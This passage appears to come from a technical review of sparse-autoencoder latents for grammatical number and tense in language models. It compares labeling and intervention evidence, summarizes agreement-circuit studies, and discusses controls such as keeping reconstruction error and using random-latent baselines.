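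PN resembles precision but is easier to score well on, because it only considers the edited partner of each sentence. A latent for the ending "-ed" could have a perfect PN on pairs like "walked" and "walks" and still fire on thousands of participles and adjectives in a treebank. Since corpus labels would expose those false positives and minimal pairs the narrative latent, it makes sense to choose latents with one kind of evidence and test them with the other.

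The quality of the pairs also matters. One published pair contrasts "stabilize the situation" with "stable the situation". The second phrase is ungrammatical, so a latent that responds to errors would distinguish the two. Another pair replaces "was a nurse" with "worked as a nurse" to test linking verbs, but a latent for the word "was" would pass that test.

Jing and colleagues found less overlap between Chinese and English in morphology and syntax than in meaning and conversational use. This doesn't necessarily contradict the widely shared latents that Brinkmann and colleagues found. Only two of the 24 properties compared were morphological, and the two languages can't share many latents for distinctions that Chinese seldom marks by changing a word's form. The Chinese plural suffix "们", for example, is used mainly on words for people.

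### From the subject to the verb

The most detailed intervention studies are about subject-verb agreement in English. To continue "The keys near the door" with "are" instead of "is", a model has to detect that "keys" is plural and carry that information past "door". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) identified latents in Pythia-70M that do this in four types of sentence. In simple sentences and inside relative clauses, latents in early layers detect the subject's number, and latents in later layers make the matching verb form more likely. *RelP* (2025) reused those dictionaries to test another way of estimating each latent's effect, with circuits of single neurons as a baseline.

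Neurons can also form a small agreement circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that 18 neurons and one attention head carry the main agreement signal in Pythia-1B, including in sentences from Wikipedia. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training, using many more components, and the circuit later became sparser. Finding a small circuit of latents therefore does not by itself show that latents are better units of explanation than neurons.

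Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, define a latent's meaning by its causes and effects, that is, by which prompts activate it and how changing it affects the next verb. They measure the effect on 367 pairs of singular and plural verbs, because a latent that affects only "is" and "are" might have to do with sentences like "is running" and not with number. In outline, the score is

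$$B = \sum_{v} w_v \,\ln \frac{P(v_{\text{singular}})}{P(v_{\text{plural}})}$$

where the weight $w_v$ is larger for verbs that the model is likely to use. A pair with a combined probability of 0.1 counts three times as much as one with a probability of 0.001. The full formula also penalizes edits that make verbs in general more or less likely.

They first look for latents whose values separate singular from plural sentences with an AUC of at least about 0.85, which is a test of how well the latent matches the label. They then take a pair such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and give the latent in the plural sentence the value it had in the singular one. The strength of the effect is the share of the gap between the two sentences that this closes:

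$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{edited}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

If $B$ is 1.5 for the singular sentence, −1 for the plural one and 0.5 after the edit, the strength is 0.6. The same calculation in the other direction measures how far a plural value moves $B$ for the singular sentence. The table shows the strongest latent in each of three models for sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees". These latents come from dictionaries for the input embeddings, so they depend only on the word itself.

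| Model | Plural sentence given the singular value | Singular sentence given the plural value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

All but one of the number latents that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in these embeddings had high values for plurals and low values for singulars. The exception was in Llama. They conclude that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, as linguists have long proposed for human languages. The dictionaries could also contribute to this pattern. Every reconstruction includes the decoder's bias, which can absorb whatever is typical, so if most nouns are singular, a dictionary may not need a separate latent for them. Lowering a plural latent is also the same edit as moving towards the singular along a single scale. The unequal strengths in Pythia and Gemma are better evidence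 of a default, but Llama's are unequal in the opposite direction.

In Pythia, different latents responded to different kinds of plural nouns. One responded most strongly to people ("men", "children"), another to objects ("lamps", "trucks"), and a third to art, religion and communication ("poems", "monks"). Each would have low recall for the label "plural", but each clearly affects the verb. The strengths of the eight embedding latents that passed the test on these sentences add up to 3.6, so they can't be separate contributions to a single gap. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that many of their latents overlap in direction and are partly redundant.

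The strongest plural-verb latent in Pythia-70M also promotes "são", "sont" and "hanno", which are plural verb forms in Portuguese, French and Italian. These are only three of its top 100 words, but they share no spelling with English plural verbs, and the model is very small.

### When labels and effects come apart

A latent can match a label without affecting the model's output. In Pythia, more latents fired on plural nouns than changed the verb. Those that fired without changing the verb may be by-products of the word's identity, or they may affect something else, such as the choice of "these" over "this". A test on verbs can't distinguish these possibilities.

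Latents can also affect the output without matching the label. When a long sentence has a plural subject, a latent in Pythia's fifth attention layer becomes active on all the words after the subject. In "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", it is active on "he" and "looking", which a treebank doesn't mark as plural. It would have very low precision for plural number, yet it helps carry the number of "birds" to the verb. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, but this latent makes a plural one more likely. Removing the latent strengthened the model's preference for the singular.

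Judging a latent only by the effect of changing it can mislead, because it may have the right effect and still play no part in the behaviour when left unedited. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent that reliably made plural verbs more likely when they raised it at the end of phrases like "The dog that the women see". The next verb has to agree with "dog", but the latent's normal value depended on whether the noun in the position of "women" was singular or plural, so the model was not using it for that agreement.

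Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar case from Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept but was disconnected from the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along this direction changed the model's answer by passing a signal from the first part to the second, a route the model did not normally use.

A latent may be important even if removing it changes little, because other latents may carry the same information. Tumurchuluun and colleagues found only small drops in accuracy when they reduced the tense latents to a tenth of their values or to zero. Removing the other latents suspected of carrying tense information at the same time would help determine whether the model uses them.

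### What an intervention needs as a control

Intervening through a dictionary can damage the model even when no latent changes, because replacing an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with the dictionary's reconstruction removes everything the dictionary failed to capture. Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on fill-in-the-blank questions with three verb forms to choose from. The model got 81% of past-tense questions right. After they inserted an existing set of dictionaries at two layers, with all the latents unchanged, it got 13%. Guessing would give about 33%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. With their own dictionaries, which had much smaller reconstruction errors, accuracy stayed at 81%.

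The safer method is to keep the reconstruction error and change only the chosen latents. If $\mathbf{f}$ is the original set of latent values and $\mathbf{f}'$ the edited set, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f})$$

When nothing is edited, this leaves the activation exactly as it was. Brinkmann and colleagues used this method in their translation experiment.

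An intervention also needs a comparison with the same number of random latents. When Jing and colleagues raised their past-tense latents to 10, GPT-4o judged that the past tense had become more prominent in the output in 12% of cases, compared with 4% for random latents. When they set the latents to zero, it judged that the past tense had become less prominent in 48% of cases, only slightly more than the 44% for random latents. As in the part-of-speech study, random latents are a weak baseline because most are inactive on any given token. Setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so the judge may have been choosing between two nearly identical texts.

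Comparison with random directions can also show that an apparently good result is meaningless. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for latents that help an attention head find the subject. They removed latents one at a time, and for 11.0% of them, the removal weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half. But the same was true for 11.6% of random directions, so they abandoned that part of the analysis.

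The size of an edit also matters, because large edits can push an activation far outside its normal range. Brinkmann and colleagues used multiples of a latent's highest recorded value, and the garden-path experiments also used values several times higher than usual. When Jing and colleagues raised past-tense latents, one of the outputs contained more past-tense verbs but was mostly nonsense. Solinsky and Pakhomov instead swapped values between two natural sentences, which keeps each latent within its usual range.

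Finally, an edit should change the intended property and leave others unchanged. For each tense, Tumurchuluun and colleagues searched for the latents and multipliers that most improved accuracy on 30 practice questions, then tested the selected latents on 500 new questions. The table shows the share of correct answers in English when they multiplied the latents by five at both layers.

| Latents they multiplied | Past questions | Present questions | Future questions |
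|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Selected for past | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Selected for present | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Selected for future | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

The present-tense latents raised accuracy on present questions by 11 points, but the past-tense latents didn't help with past questions and raised accuracy on future ones by 7 points. This is partly because every latent selected for the past or the present was also selected for the future. Some of these latents may help the model answer the question without favouring any tense. The experiment had no random latents for comparison, so part of the improvement could also come from the edits themselves.

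The same English latents had mixed effects in German. Those selected for the present raised accuracy on present questions from 0.61 to 0.72, but those selected for the future lowered accuracy on future questions from 0.43 to 0.36. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest that the cause is German word order, because English "will" comes right before the verb, while the German auxiliary "wird" can be far from it. Their dictionaries' training data also contained no German text.

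Even a well-controlled edit may not require a dictionary. A researcher can average a model's activations over plural sentences and over singular ones, then use the difference as the direction for an edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of controlling a model's output language in which edits of this kind scored 84.5 and a version using latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers, so the dictionary may not be the only cause of the gap. For someone who just wants plural verbs, the simpler method is a better first choice. Latents are more useful for finding out how a model divides up a category like the plural, which a single direction can't show.
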